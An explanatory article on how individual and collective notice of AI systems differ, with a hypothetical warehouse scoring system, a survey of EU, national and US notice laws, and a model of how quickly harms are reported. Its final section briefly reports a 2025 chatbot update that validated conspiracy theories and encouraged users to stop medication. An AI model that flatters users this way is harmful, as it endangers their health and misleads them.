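# Collective and individual notice in the oversight of AI systems

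## What are collective notice and individual notice?

Laws on artificial intelligence often require an organisation that uses an AI system on people to disclose information about it. Individual notice is information that goes directly to each person the system affects, and collective notice is information that goes to a body representing those people. Some laws require one, some the other and some both. The choice matters for oversight because a harmful system can run for a long time before anyone outside the organisation realises that it does harm, and how soon someone does depends partly on who has which information.

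Much of the experience with both kinds of notice comes from the workplace. Employers increasingly use software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers, which researchers call algorithmic management. It began on gig-work platforms. It has since spread to retail, warehouses and healthcare, according to *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026), a set of policy proposals from Oxford.

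A hypothetical warehouse has 400 workers and a works council, a body that employees elect and that has legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent. In January the owner installs software that assigns shifts and flags workers for dismissal. To produce the flags, the software compares each worker's parcel-scanning pace with a target and adds a penalty for every missed shift. A manager looks at each flag and usually confirms it. This mechanism is fairly ordinary. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions*, an essay on new Californian rules, opens with a warehouse worker whose scanner counts the seconds between tasks and who receives automatic written warnings.

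Every worker in the invented warehouse gets a one-page individual notice in the staff app. Marta, who picks orders, learns from it that the software exists, that it uses her scans and attendance, that she could lose her job over a bad score, and that she may ask for a human review. In May the software flags her, and a second notice gives her own figures, including two missed shifts in April. She knows at once that the record is false, because she worked both shifts at the returns desk, where nobody uses a scanner. Neither notice shows how many colleagues the software also flagged, or who they were.

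The works council gets a collective notice. Before the launch it receives the vendor's description of the system, the full list of inputs with their weights, and the score that triggers a flag. After the launch it receives a quarterly table of flags by age, contract and shift. By July the software has flagged 12 of the 80 workers over 55 (15%) and 12 of the other 320 (3.75%), so the rate for older workers is four times the rate for everyone else. But nothing in the table would lead the council to Marta's two shifts, because the totals include false flags without distinguishing them from true ones.

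### Unions and works councils

At work, a collective notice usually goes to a union or a works council. In Germany, the advice service Faire Mobilität explains, a union covers a whole industry and anyone who works in it can join, whoever their employer is, while a works council covers one company. The German union confederation DGB (2024) adds that all the employees of an establishment elect the works council, which represents all of them, including those who belong to no union, whereas a union's first duty is to its members.

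Other countries divide the work differently. Of the 30 European states that worker-participation.eu compares, five rely mainly on works councils, thirteen provide for both works councils and unions, four provide for elected employee representatives with less clearly defined powers, and eight rely almost entirely on unions. Where both exist, works councils generally handle information and consultation while unions bargain over pay and conditions, although in Spain works councils bargain too. The term "workers' representative" covers any union, works council or elected delegate with the right, by law or agreement, to act for a workforce.

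### What the recipient does not settle

The two notices in the warehouse example differ more than they have to. The owner could have posted the quarterly table in the canteen for all 400 workers to read, and sent the works council only the one-page staff notice. A notice's content, timing and form, and the powers that come with it, can vary no matter who receives it. People who argue for collective or individual notice often have one of these features in mind.

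The content of a notice is the feature most easily confused with its recipient. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI by the think tank CERRE, divides explanations into local and global. A local explanation covers one output, such as a refused loan. A global explanation covers the whole system, including how it was built and trained, its purpose and its weaknesses. CERRE compares a global explanation to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. Adams-Prassl's proposals include global information in both individual and collective notice, so the local/global distinction does not match the individual/collective one. They list eleven items that an employer should give each worker, most of them global, including even the weights of the inputs. Representatives would get the same system-level information, as well as the right to ask for more detail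 and receive an answer within a month, and access to data on individual workers who consent.

The local and global labels do not quite cover that last item, because a record of what a system has done to several hundred people differs from a description of how it works. The council in the warehouse could have studied the vendor's documents for weeks without finding any mention of age, since age was never an input. The quarterly table showed the gap because it counted results.

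Notice also varies in timing. An organisation can give it before deploying a system, when making a decision, or when somebody asks. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* distinguishes explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Nobody can explain a decision before it exists, so early notice can only describe the system. Adams-Prassl would have employers inform each worker during the application, with the job offer, and then at least once a year, as well as on request and whenever the risk changes. The Roosevelt Institute points out that early individual notice under the Californian rules will mostly arrive during onboarding, when a new employee is in a poor position to assess or refuse the terms. A works council that hears of a system before launch doesn't have this difficulty, but it still needs time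 to read the information. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002), its general law on informing and consulting employees, therefore requires information to arrive early enough for representatives to study it adequately.

The form of a notice is, roughly, either prose or data. Adams-Prassl wants the notice to individuals to be concise and in plain language, and wants representatives to be able to draw worker data continuously in a machine-readable format. Brevity helps because people stop taking in long notices, but CERRE points out that simplifying means leaving things out, some of which may matter to some readers. Form also limits what a reader can do with a notice. Nobody can work out a dismissal rate from a page of prose, however clear, and few order pickers have the time or training to do much with a file of raw scores.

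The remaining feature is the powers that come with the notice. The weakest is information alone, which the recipient may read and examine. Consultation is a duty to hear representatives before deciding, but not to obtain their agreement. Under the European Union directive, it includes a meeting with the employer and a reasoned response to any opinion the representatives give. Co-determination is stronger because representatives can withhold consent, and the employer must then agree terms with them or go to arbitration. In most places this is still not a veto because, as worker-participation.eu notes, an arbitration panel, a court or a clause in a collective agreement can almost always override the refusal.

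Individuals can have powers too. Through an access request, a person can legally demand a copy of the data an organisation holds on them and information on how it uses that data. Review requires a human to look at a decision again. Adams-Prassl's version would let Marta demand written reasons, contest them, talk to somebody with authority over the case, and have the decision corrected if the facts were wrong.

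Powers can also come with restrictions. The same EU directive lets an employer share information in confidence when the business has a legitimate interest in secrecy, and representatives are then not allowed to reveal it to the employees they represent. A works council could know about the age gap but not be allowed to publish the table.

This makes the two kinds of notice hard to compare. Suppose a workplace with a strong works council quickly finds a fault in its software, and a workplace where each employee got a leaflet does not. The notice went to different recipients, but the two workplaces probably also differed in what data the recipients got, when they got it and whether they had the right to ask questions. Any of these differences might explain the result.

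### Single-case harm and pattern harm

Marta's flag is a single-case harm, meaning a harm that the affected person can recognise from their own case. She can do this by comparing the record with her own memory of April. The gap between older and younger workers is a pattern harm, which shows only when someone compares many cases. The record and notice for each of the 12 older workers with a flag may correctly show that they were below the target, but none of them can tell from their own file whether the target is unfair to people of their age.

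The same problem arises in lending. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that a bank customer who is refused a loan cannot see whether the bank's system turns down a disproportionate share of women. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) explains that people have long judged whether they are treated fairly by looking at things such as which colleagues get promoted or what other shops charge. Automated discrimination is subtler and gives them less to look at, so its victims may never realise that they lost out. The remedy is to compare outcomes across whole groups, because discrimination is easier to see there than in one person's case, even where the intention stays hidden, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes in its discussion of American law.

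In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) reprints an earlier blueprint, written with four colleagues, that uses this to argue for collective access to data. In their example, individual negotiations can create a pay gap between men and women over the years without the employer noticing, and representatives who watch for discrimination and hold everyone's pay data are likely to spot it. The argument is persuasive that someone needs everyone's data, but less conclusive that it should be representatives, since anyone with the same data and motive could make the comparison, including workers who pool their own notices.

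The definitions do not separate the two harms cleanly. A person can recognise a single-case harm only if they see the relevant record. Adams-Prassl describes firms that screen job applicants against criminal-record databases and confuse one person with another. An applicant who reads such a report will spot the mistake immediately, but one who just hears nothing back may assume that a better candidate got the job. One fault can also produce both harms. If the software marks everyone at the returns desk as absent, each worker can recognise their own false record, but someone has to compare several of these records to see that the desk is the cause.

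Pattern harm also differs from the "collective harm" in *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), which distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by who or what suffers. Single-case and pattern harm differ in the evidence someone needs to notice them. An older worker who loses a job because of a skewed target suffers an individual loss, but the reason is visible only in a table of many cases.

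### Warning, recognition and correction

Detection time is the time from a system's first harmful use until someone outside its operator recognises the harm. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, here the warehouse owner and the managers. If an analyst in the head office had noticed the age gap in March and kept quiet, that would not have ended the detection time. Marta and the members of the works council are also employees, but they count as outsiders because they do not run the system and are not responsible for it.

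The dates of the first warning, recognition and correction are easy to confuse. The first warning is the earliest sign visible to anyone outside that something may be wrong. Recognition comes when an outsider identifies the harm and connects it with the system. Correction comes when the operator stops the harm or repairs its cause. Suppose that the skewed flags in the warehouse begin in February. In May, two older pickers complain to a member of the works council that the targets have become impossible. This is a warning, but at that point the complaint could as easily be about a bad month or a difficult supervisor. The council recognises the harm in July, when it reads the table, and the owner changes the target in November. Detection time is the five months from February to July, while the harm lasts nine months, from February to November.

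For Marta, the dates are much closer together. The flag was the first harmful use of the false record, the second notice reached her the same day, and warning and recognition came in the same minute. Correction could still take weeks, and it might fix only her file, leaving the fault at the returns desk in place for the next person.

For detection time, recognition requires only that somebody outside has seen the disadvantage and traced it to the software. It does not require proof that the law was broken. A measure that falls more heavily on one group can be lawful if it has an objective and reasonable justification. The owner may think the scanning target has one, and a court could take years to decide.

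The distinction between recognising a harm and correcting it matters because the powers attached to a notice affect each differently. Access to data mostly helps people recognise a harm, while co-determination and review mostly help them stop it. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the Californian access right gives workers an explanation after certain decisions but no right to have them reconsidered or corrected, so a harm could continue there even if a worker recognised it on the first day.

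### Public registers and reports to regulators

A public register resembles collective notice because it can inform people other than the affected individual, but it isn't addressed to anyone in particular. The Roosevelt Institute proposes one for California, in which employers would have to list each automated management tool, its purpose, the kinds of personal information it processes and the kinds of decision it informs. An entry could alert a journalist or a union organiser to the warehouse software, but it would not show whom the software had flagged, and a worker would have to go looking for the entry.

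A regulator that receives a report acts for the public and may have thousands of other firms to watch. Unlike a works council, it can often investigate and impose penalties, but it has nobody on the warehouse floor to hear the two pickers complain in May. Some reports also stay with the firm until the regulator asks for them. Under the Californian rules, for example, businesses submit a yearly summary of their risk assessments and hand over a full assessment only on request.

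One document can serve several of these recipients. Adams-Prassl proposes that employers assess the effects of their management software every year, publish a version without confidential technical and commercial details, and give the full text to regulators and workers' representatives. Such schemes can easily leave out representatives. CERRE used European legal texts to identify four audiences for explanations: data scientists, the people who operate a system, the citizens it affects, and a group of regulators, judges and auditors. It did not list unions and works councils as a separate audience.

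## Whom do current laws require to be told about an AI system?

In the European Union, an employer who installs software like the warehouse owner's must usually inform both the staff and any representatives they have. Data protection law requires individual notice to each worker. Collective notice comes mainly from national labour law, so the content of the notice and the powers that come with it vary by country. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to inform both groups, but not before December 2027. In the United States, recent state laws on automated decisions require only individual notice.

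### The AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, the relevant notice duties fall on deployers, the organisations that use a system. These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the employment entry covers tools that filter job applications, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance.

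Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform "workers' representatives and the affected workers" before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The employer only has to tell them that it will use the system on them. The warehouse owner could comply by posting two sentences in the staff app and sending the same two to the works council in a letter, without naming any input or the score that triggers a flag. The article does not require the employer to consult them, but the notice must follow European and national procedures for informing workers where these apply.

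Article 26(11) covers a wider group. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, including applicants for loans or public benefits, must tell those people that they are doing so. The article requires as little detail as Article 26(7), does not say when deployers must give notice, and does not require them to give representatives a copy. Job applicants probably fall under this article alone, since they do not yet work for the employer.

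Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation after a decision, if they ask for one. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Marta could presumably learn from this that two missed shifts counted against her. Article 86 would not entitle her to a new decision, but Article 85 lets any person or organisation, including a union, complain to the authority that supervises the Act.

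Article 26(7) does not yet bind employers, although law firms have disagreed about this. Article 26 belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed Sections 1 to 3 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Both notice duties in Article 26 were postponed with them, so neither has ever applied. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources in the EU* (2026), a client note from February, presents Article 26(7) as a duty that employers already had, regardless of any postponement, which was wrong even in February. The note is right, however, that national duties to inform and consult do not depend on the Act's timetable.

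It is harder to say when Article 86 applies. It is outside Chapter III, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless treats its practical reach as following the high-risk timetable. This is probably correct, because Article 6(2), the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 111(2) supports the same reading. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before Chapter III applies, the Act binds its suppliers and users only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This covers every system in use today. A court could still decide that the list in Annex III is enough for a right to an explanation now, but a worker who wanted an explanation in December 2026 would do better to rely on another law.

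Under Article 111(2), if the warehouse software is in service before the 2027 date and its design never changes significantly, the owner may never have to notify anyone under the AI Act. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amendment extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so an employer could perhaps install an old product in 2029 and still not have to give notice. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

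The warehouse software might also fall outside the Act simply because it isn't AI in the legal sense. The Act's definition covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act probably applies if the software learned its weights from past dismissals, but probably not if the vendor's engineers chose the scanning target and the penalty for missed shifts by hand. Marta would have no way to tell which was the case. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, count this among the gaps in EU protection.

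Article 2(11) still allows countries to keep or introduce laws that favour workers more, and to encourage collective agreements that do so. The Act's preamble (*Recital 92*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) leaves existing duties to inform and consult unchanged, and presents the Act's own notice as covering cases where those duties do not apply.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers employers of any size and any software that processes personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to notify each person when they collect data from that person, or normally within a month if the data come from someone else. The notice must include the purposes of the processing and who receives the data. For certain automated decisions, it must also include meaningful information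 about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Under Article 15, people can request much of the same information, along with a copy of their own data.

Article 22 lets people act on the information they receive. It gives them a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out. The word "solely" could exclude Marta's case, because a manager looks at each flag. But the manager usually confirms it, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A warehouse score might qualify by the same reasoning.

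The Court said more about what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. Under this ruling, a worker in Marta's position could get a good account of her own flag, but not of her colleagues' flags.

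The GDPR gives representatives much less. Article 35 requires organisations to assess risky processing in advance, and under Article 35(9) they must seek the views of the people concerned "or their representatives", but only "where appropriate". The article does not oblige an employer to share the finished assessment. Article 80 allows a person to authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to the data protection authority or go to court for them, and countries may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. The organisation must work in the public interest and be active in data protection, which not every union can show. Article 80 also depends on someone already suspecting a breach of the regulation, and it doesn't entitle the organisation to receive everyone's notices, so it is more useful for stopping a harm than for discovering one.

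The regulation also does not cover everything a workforce might object to. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can satisfy data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

### National labour law

The strongest collective rights come from national law, and several countries had them before the AI Act. The EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees sets the common minimum. It covers decisions likely to bring substantial changes in work organisation, which can include adopting new management software, but leaves much of the detail to each country.

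Germany gives the most power to the body that must be told, the works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council has a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends to do with it, so software that records scanning pace clearly counts. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The employer must also tell the council in good time when it plans to use AI, and give the council the documents it needs for its tasks. These include checking that the employer obeys laws that protect employees, such as the ban on age discrimination. The council could therefore plausibly demand a table of flags by age even if nobody had promised it one.

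The German council can also have an outside expert help it understand the information it receives, at the employer's expense. Before 2021 it had to show that it needed the expert. Since an amendment that year, it no longer has to show this when it has to assess AI. The employer and the council still have to agree on who the expert is and what the work costs.

Spain's rule is narrower but more specific about what employers must disclose. A 2021 law, passed mainly to protect delivery riders, added a paragraph to the Workers' Statute that covers employers in every sector. They must inform the works council of the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. The paragraph sets no deadline. The council cannot veto the system, but another part of the same article lets it give an opinion before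 the employer introduces a system for organising or monitoring work. The paragraph does not require employers to give the same information to individual workers.

Portugal requires both individual and collective notice. *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Cuatrecasas's guide to the 2026 changes, lists the Spanish duty among those already in force, along with a Portuguese duty to inform each affected employee, the works council and the union representatives about algorithms.

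Italian law also requires employers to inform both workers and their union representatives, and to give them more information. Under a 2022 decree, employers who use fully automated systems to hire, assign, monitor, evaluate or dismiss people must explain to each worker, before the job starts, what the system is for, how it works, and which data and main parameters it uses. They must also describe its accuracy and any potentially discriminatory effects of the measures used to assess it. They must give the same information to the union representatives in the company. A worker can ask for further data directly or through the union, and the employer has 30 days to answer in writing. A 2023 amendment weakened the duty by limiting it to fully automated systems and exempting trade secrets. The warehouse owner could argue that the decree doesn't cover the software because the manager's confirmation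 means it isn't fully automated.

Crowell & Moring cite a Belgian national collective agreement of 1983 that requires employers to consult workers' representatives about new technology with significant collective consequences for employment, work organisation or working conditions. The agreement does not mention algorithms, but it covers them when they have such consequences.

### Platform work and the Quality Jobs Act

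The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 distinguishes more carefully than the AI Act between what individuals and representatives receive. It covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number in the EU at about 43 million.

Under the directive, a platform must disclose what its systems monitor, which decisions they make or support, and the main parameters behind those decisions and their relative importance. It must also disclose its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Each person gets a concise version of this information about the systems that directly affect them, no later than the first working day and again before relevant changes. Representatives get a comprehensive version covering all relevant systems before the platform uses those systems.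 Each person can also request the comprehensive version.

Individuals and representatives also have different powers. An individual can demand an explanation of a decision, written reasons for a suspension, and a human review with an answer within two weeks. The platform must consult representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes its use, and they may bring in an expert of their choice. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. Representatives of self-employed couriers receive information but have no right to be consulted.

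A directive generally binds private companies only after a country has written it into national law, and most countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had adopted the necessary laws (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia). About half of the other 24 were debating bills. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery, drivers* (Stawiska 2026) put the final number at four. So did *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász 2026), a Hungarian news report whose keywords add Lithuania to the other three. Germany was so far behind that its upper house, the Bundesrat, had to urge the government to present a draft (Bronowicka and Kocher 2026, *Employees without Employers*). In countries that missed the deadline, couriers have to rely on the GDPR and existing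 national law, such as Spain's 2021 rule on works councils.

The European Commission plans to extend some of these protections to ordinary employment through a Quality Jobs Act. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that the responsible vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. There was no report of its adoption by 5 December 2026. Once adopted by the Commission, it would still be a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states would have to negotiate. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to let workers and their representatives know which systems an employer uses and which data and criteria shape important decisions. They also want workers to be able to bargain collectively over the design and introduction of systems, because they think workers who hear about a system shortly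 before it is installed have no real influence.

### State laws in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the German or Spanish duty. A union with bargaining rights can ask an employer for information relevant to its work, which may well include information about management software, but the union has to know about the software before it can ask. The recent state laws and New York City's law on hiring tools instead require notice to individuals.

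Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions without notifying employees. The statute leaves the timing and form of the notice to rules from the state's human rights department. It also bans the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in these decisions. An employee who suspects such an effect can bring a complaint, but the notice need not contain anything that would raise that suspicion.

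Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is more detailed, but its future has been uncertain since the governor signed it. As enacted, it requires an organisation to tell a person before a high-risk system makes, or is a substantial factor in, an important decision on matters such as a job, a loan or housing. If the decision is adverse, the organisation must give the person the main reasons and the kinds of data involved, and let them correct false data and appeal, to a human where technically feasible. The Act gives no role to workers' representatives. In 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and pressure for a narrower law continued. The Act is therefore best read as evidence of what Colorado's lawmakers wanted in 2024.

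California's privacy agency issued the rules that the Roosevelt Institute criticises. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Businesses will then have to explain, before using a system for a significant decision, what it is for, how it works, and how a person can opt out or ask for access. In some cases, businesses can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out. These requirements cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If Marta's manager understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to reject the flag, the warehouse owner may not have to give notice. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required separate written notice to workers.

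### Workplaces without a representative

A law that requires notice to employee representatives has to provide for workplaces that have none. The oldest American example is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, which isn't about AI. It generally requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. The employer must notify the affected employees' representative or, if there isn't one, each affected employee. It must also notify state and local government.

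Federal regulations require the notice to an employee representative to list the affected job titles and the names of the people who hold those jobs. An individual's notice covers the expected date of that person's job loss, whether it is permanent, and a few practical details. A union could therefore see from its notice that the layoffs fell mostly on one department, while employees without a union would have to ask their coworkers.

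The Platform Work Directive has a similar fallback. If there are no representatives, the platform must inform the workers directly, in a written document in plain language, of decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change their use. Unlike representatives, the workers have no right to be consulted before the decision or to have an expert's help at the platform's expense.

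In Italy, if a company has no union representatives, the employer must send the information to the local offices of the leading national unions. Staff there have experience of other workplaces, but they may not know the company or have much reason to read the information. Workers still receive individual notice. In Germany, by contrast, co-determination applies only if employees have elected a works council. Without one, the employer does not owe each worker a substitute.

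### The rules compared

The table compares the main rules. Its Colorado entry shows the 2024 Act as enacted, but with the start date that was set in 2025.

| Law | Recipient | Content | Timing | Attached power | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 26(7) | Workers' representatives and affected workers | Fact of use | Before use | None of its own | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Art. 26(11) | Each person facing a decision | Fact of use | No date set | None of its own | 2 December 2027 |
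| AI Act, Art. 86 | Person affected by a decision | Role of the system, main elements of the decision | After the decision, on request | Explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| GDPR, Arts. 13–15 and 22 | Each person | Use of their data, logic of certain automated decisions | At collection and on request | Human intervention and challenge, for solely automated decisions | In force |
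| Platform Work Directive | Each person and representatives | Main parameters and their importance, in more detail for representatives | By the first working day; before use for representatives | Review for individuals; consultation and an expert for representatives | National laws due 2 December 2026, mostly late |
| Germany | Works council | Planned use of AI, with documents | At the planning stage | Co-determination and an expert | In force |
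| Spain | Works council | Parameters, rules and instructions | No fixed date | Opinion on systems for monitoring work | In force |
| Italy | Each worker and the union | Purpose, logic, parameters, accuracy | Before the job starts | Access to further data | In force |
| WARN Act | Representative or, failing one, each employee | Layoff dates; also names and job titles for representatives | 60 days before | Back pay if the employer gives no notice | In force |
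| Illinois | Employees | Fact of use | Left to state rules | Discrimination complaint | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | Each person facing a decision | Purpose of the system; reasons if the decision is adverse | Before and after the decision | Correction and appeal | 30 June 2026 |
| California | Each person facing a decision | Purpose, how the system works, rights | Before use | Opt-out or appeal, and access | 1 January 2027 |

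Most of the entries under "content" describe a system or a single decision. Hardly any require the organisation to count the system's outcomes across everyone affected, and it was a count of this kind that exposed the age gap in the warehouse. Representatives are more likely to get such counts, since they can ask for more information in Germany and under the Platform Work Directive, but they usually have to think to ask.

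### Notices that contain results

The Platform Work Directive contains one of the few duties to examine the effects of automated systems. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how these systems' decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment at work. Workers' representatives take part and receive information on the outcome, and individuals can request it. However, a harm that began just after one evaluation might not be evaluated for almost two years.

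Individual notice can also include results. Under the US Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, an employer running a group layoff may ask workers aged 40 or over to give up their right to sue for age discrimination, usually in return for severance pay. The employer must then give each of them a list of the job titles and ages of everyone selected, and the ages of those in the same job classification or unit who were not. If the warehouse owner dismissed the 24 flagged workers in this way, any older picker among them could use the list to calculate the fourfold difference without a union's help. But workers get the list only after the employer has chosen whom to dismiss, and only if it wants the waiver.

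Under Illinois's law on AI analysis of video interviews, an employer that relies on the software alone to decide whom to interview in person must report to the state each year the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invited and of those it did not. A state department checks the figures for racial bias. Applicants receive a notice before the video interview that explains how the AI works and which general characteristics it uses, but the notice does not include the figures.

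Counts of this kind require data on race, health or other sensitive traits, which European employers are often not allowed to process. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment lets deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but does not require them to look for bias. One safeguard forbids passing the data to other parties, so a works council could not run its own test on the raw records and would depend on the employer for a summary. The warehouse table would not have needed this permission, because age is not one of the specially protected traits.

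## Why would one kind of notice reveal a harm sooner than the other?

A notice reveals a harm only if people receive it, read it, recognise that something is wrong and report it. Often somebody must also compare several cases before anyone can act. Individual notice goes to many people who each know one case well, while collective notice goes to a few representatives who may see every case but have experienced hardly any of them. Individual notice should therefore reveal harms sooner when they are recognisable from a single case, and collective notice should reveal them sooner when they appear only as a pattern across cases. A simple calculation supports this, although the result depends on how many people report and how much data the representatives get.

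### From notice to detection

In the invented warehouse, the works council will probably read what it receives, because it has only a few members and studying the employer's documents is part of their job. The 400 workers get a page in the staff app in January, when few of them have any reason to open it. Marta is more likely to read her second notice because it is about the software flagging her for dismissal. Whether people read a notice probably depends at least as much on what they stand to lose as on how clear it is.

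People can read a notice without recognising a harm. In the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they realise that an experience has harmed them, blame when they hold somebody else responsible, and claim when they seek a remedy from whoever they blame. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they saw their breathing as a problem. Felstiner and colleagues argue that most injuries never get past these early stages, and that naming may matter most. They admit that naming is hard to study, because asking people about an injury can change whether they notice it.

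When a harm comes from a factual mistake, an individual notice can help the person recognise it almost automatically. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed the decision. A borrower refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would learn that the bank would have approved it at £45,000. Marta would learn that the software would not have flagged her without the two missed shifts in April. She can check whether she missed those shifts without knowing how the software works, and if she didn't, she knows what to contest.

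The same kind of explanation could make an older picker with an accurate record less likely to recognize the harm. It might tell him that six more parcels an hour would have kept him off the list, which is true but suggests that he is the problem. Twelve older workers who received accurate notices like this could each conclude that they are simply getting slow. Felstiner and colleagues point out that people who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury or to complain about it. CERRE likewise warns that explanations can make a system's users complacent.

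Someone who recognises a harm may still keep quiet. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, point out that workers hold back information if they expect management to use it against them, for example by cutting piece rates or speeding up the line. In their model, a works council encourages workers to speak because it gives them some control over what the firm does with the information. The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. They drew on interviews with managers, and knew of no statistical study showing that communication through councils increases the combined gains of firms and workers.

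A complaint to a council member can be useful even if the employer never hears it. Felstiner and colleagues count a grievance as dropped if people voice it only to those close to them, because whoever is responsible doesn't learn of it. But detection depends mainly on the same listener hearing several complaints and noticing what they have in common. A listener can also stop a complaint from going further. The article describes lawyers who persuade consumers that a grievance isn't worth pursuing, and a council member who hears about impossible targets could easily do the same.

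The steps come in a different order for each kind of harm. Marta can recognise the harm to her before she reports it. Strictly, the detection time ends when she recognises it, but nobody else can act until she tells someone, so the date of the first report is usually more informative. With a pattern harm, comparison comes before recognition, so workers would have to share records that look normal to them before knowing that anything is wrong.

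Action is the last step and is part of correction, but whether people expect it affects the earlier steps. By the definition Felstiner and colleagues use, people have a grievance only if they believe something could be done about the injury. A worker who expects no remedy has little reason to read a notice closely or report what it reveals.

### The chance that anyone reports

If n people receive a notice, a share r of them read it, and a share q of the readers recognise a harm and report it, then each person reports with a probability of rq. The chance that at least one of them reports is

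1 − (1 − rq)^n

The expression in brackets is the chance that one person stays silent. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that everyone does.

With 10,000 people, and r and q both at 1%, the chance of at least one report is 63%, even though 99% of people ignore the notice. But one report may not achieve much, because whoever receives it cannot easily tell a fault in the system from a misunderstanding and might want five similar reports before looking into it. The chance of five or more is about 0.4%.

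These rates are illustrative, and some studies of online terms have measured even lower reading rates. Small changes in the rates greatly affect the chance of a report. If r and q were both 2%, the chance of at least one report would be 98%, and the chance of five or more would be 37%. The chance also depends on the number of people. In a warehouse with 400 workers, rates of 1% give only a 4% chance of any report.

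The formula holds only if people act independently, which is unlikely when they all read the same text. For example, the wording might have an even chance of hiding the problem completely, so that nobody reports it, and an even chance of being clear enough to raise q to 2%. The average number of reports would still be one, but the chance of at least one report would fall from 63% to 43%.

A public report also encourages other people to report. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman who said on Chicago television that she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories. Publicity from the first report makes the fifth much more likely, though it can't help bring about the first.

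Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, after an update made the chatbot validate conspiracy theories and encourage users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue for permanent systems that collect individual reports, look for patterns in them and lead to action. They know of no such system for AI in mainstream use. ChatGPT's users drew attention to the fault without one because it seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming posts. Posts about a dull fault that affects a small group would probably not spread like this.

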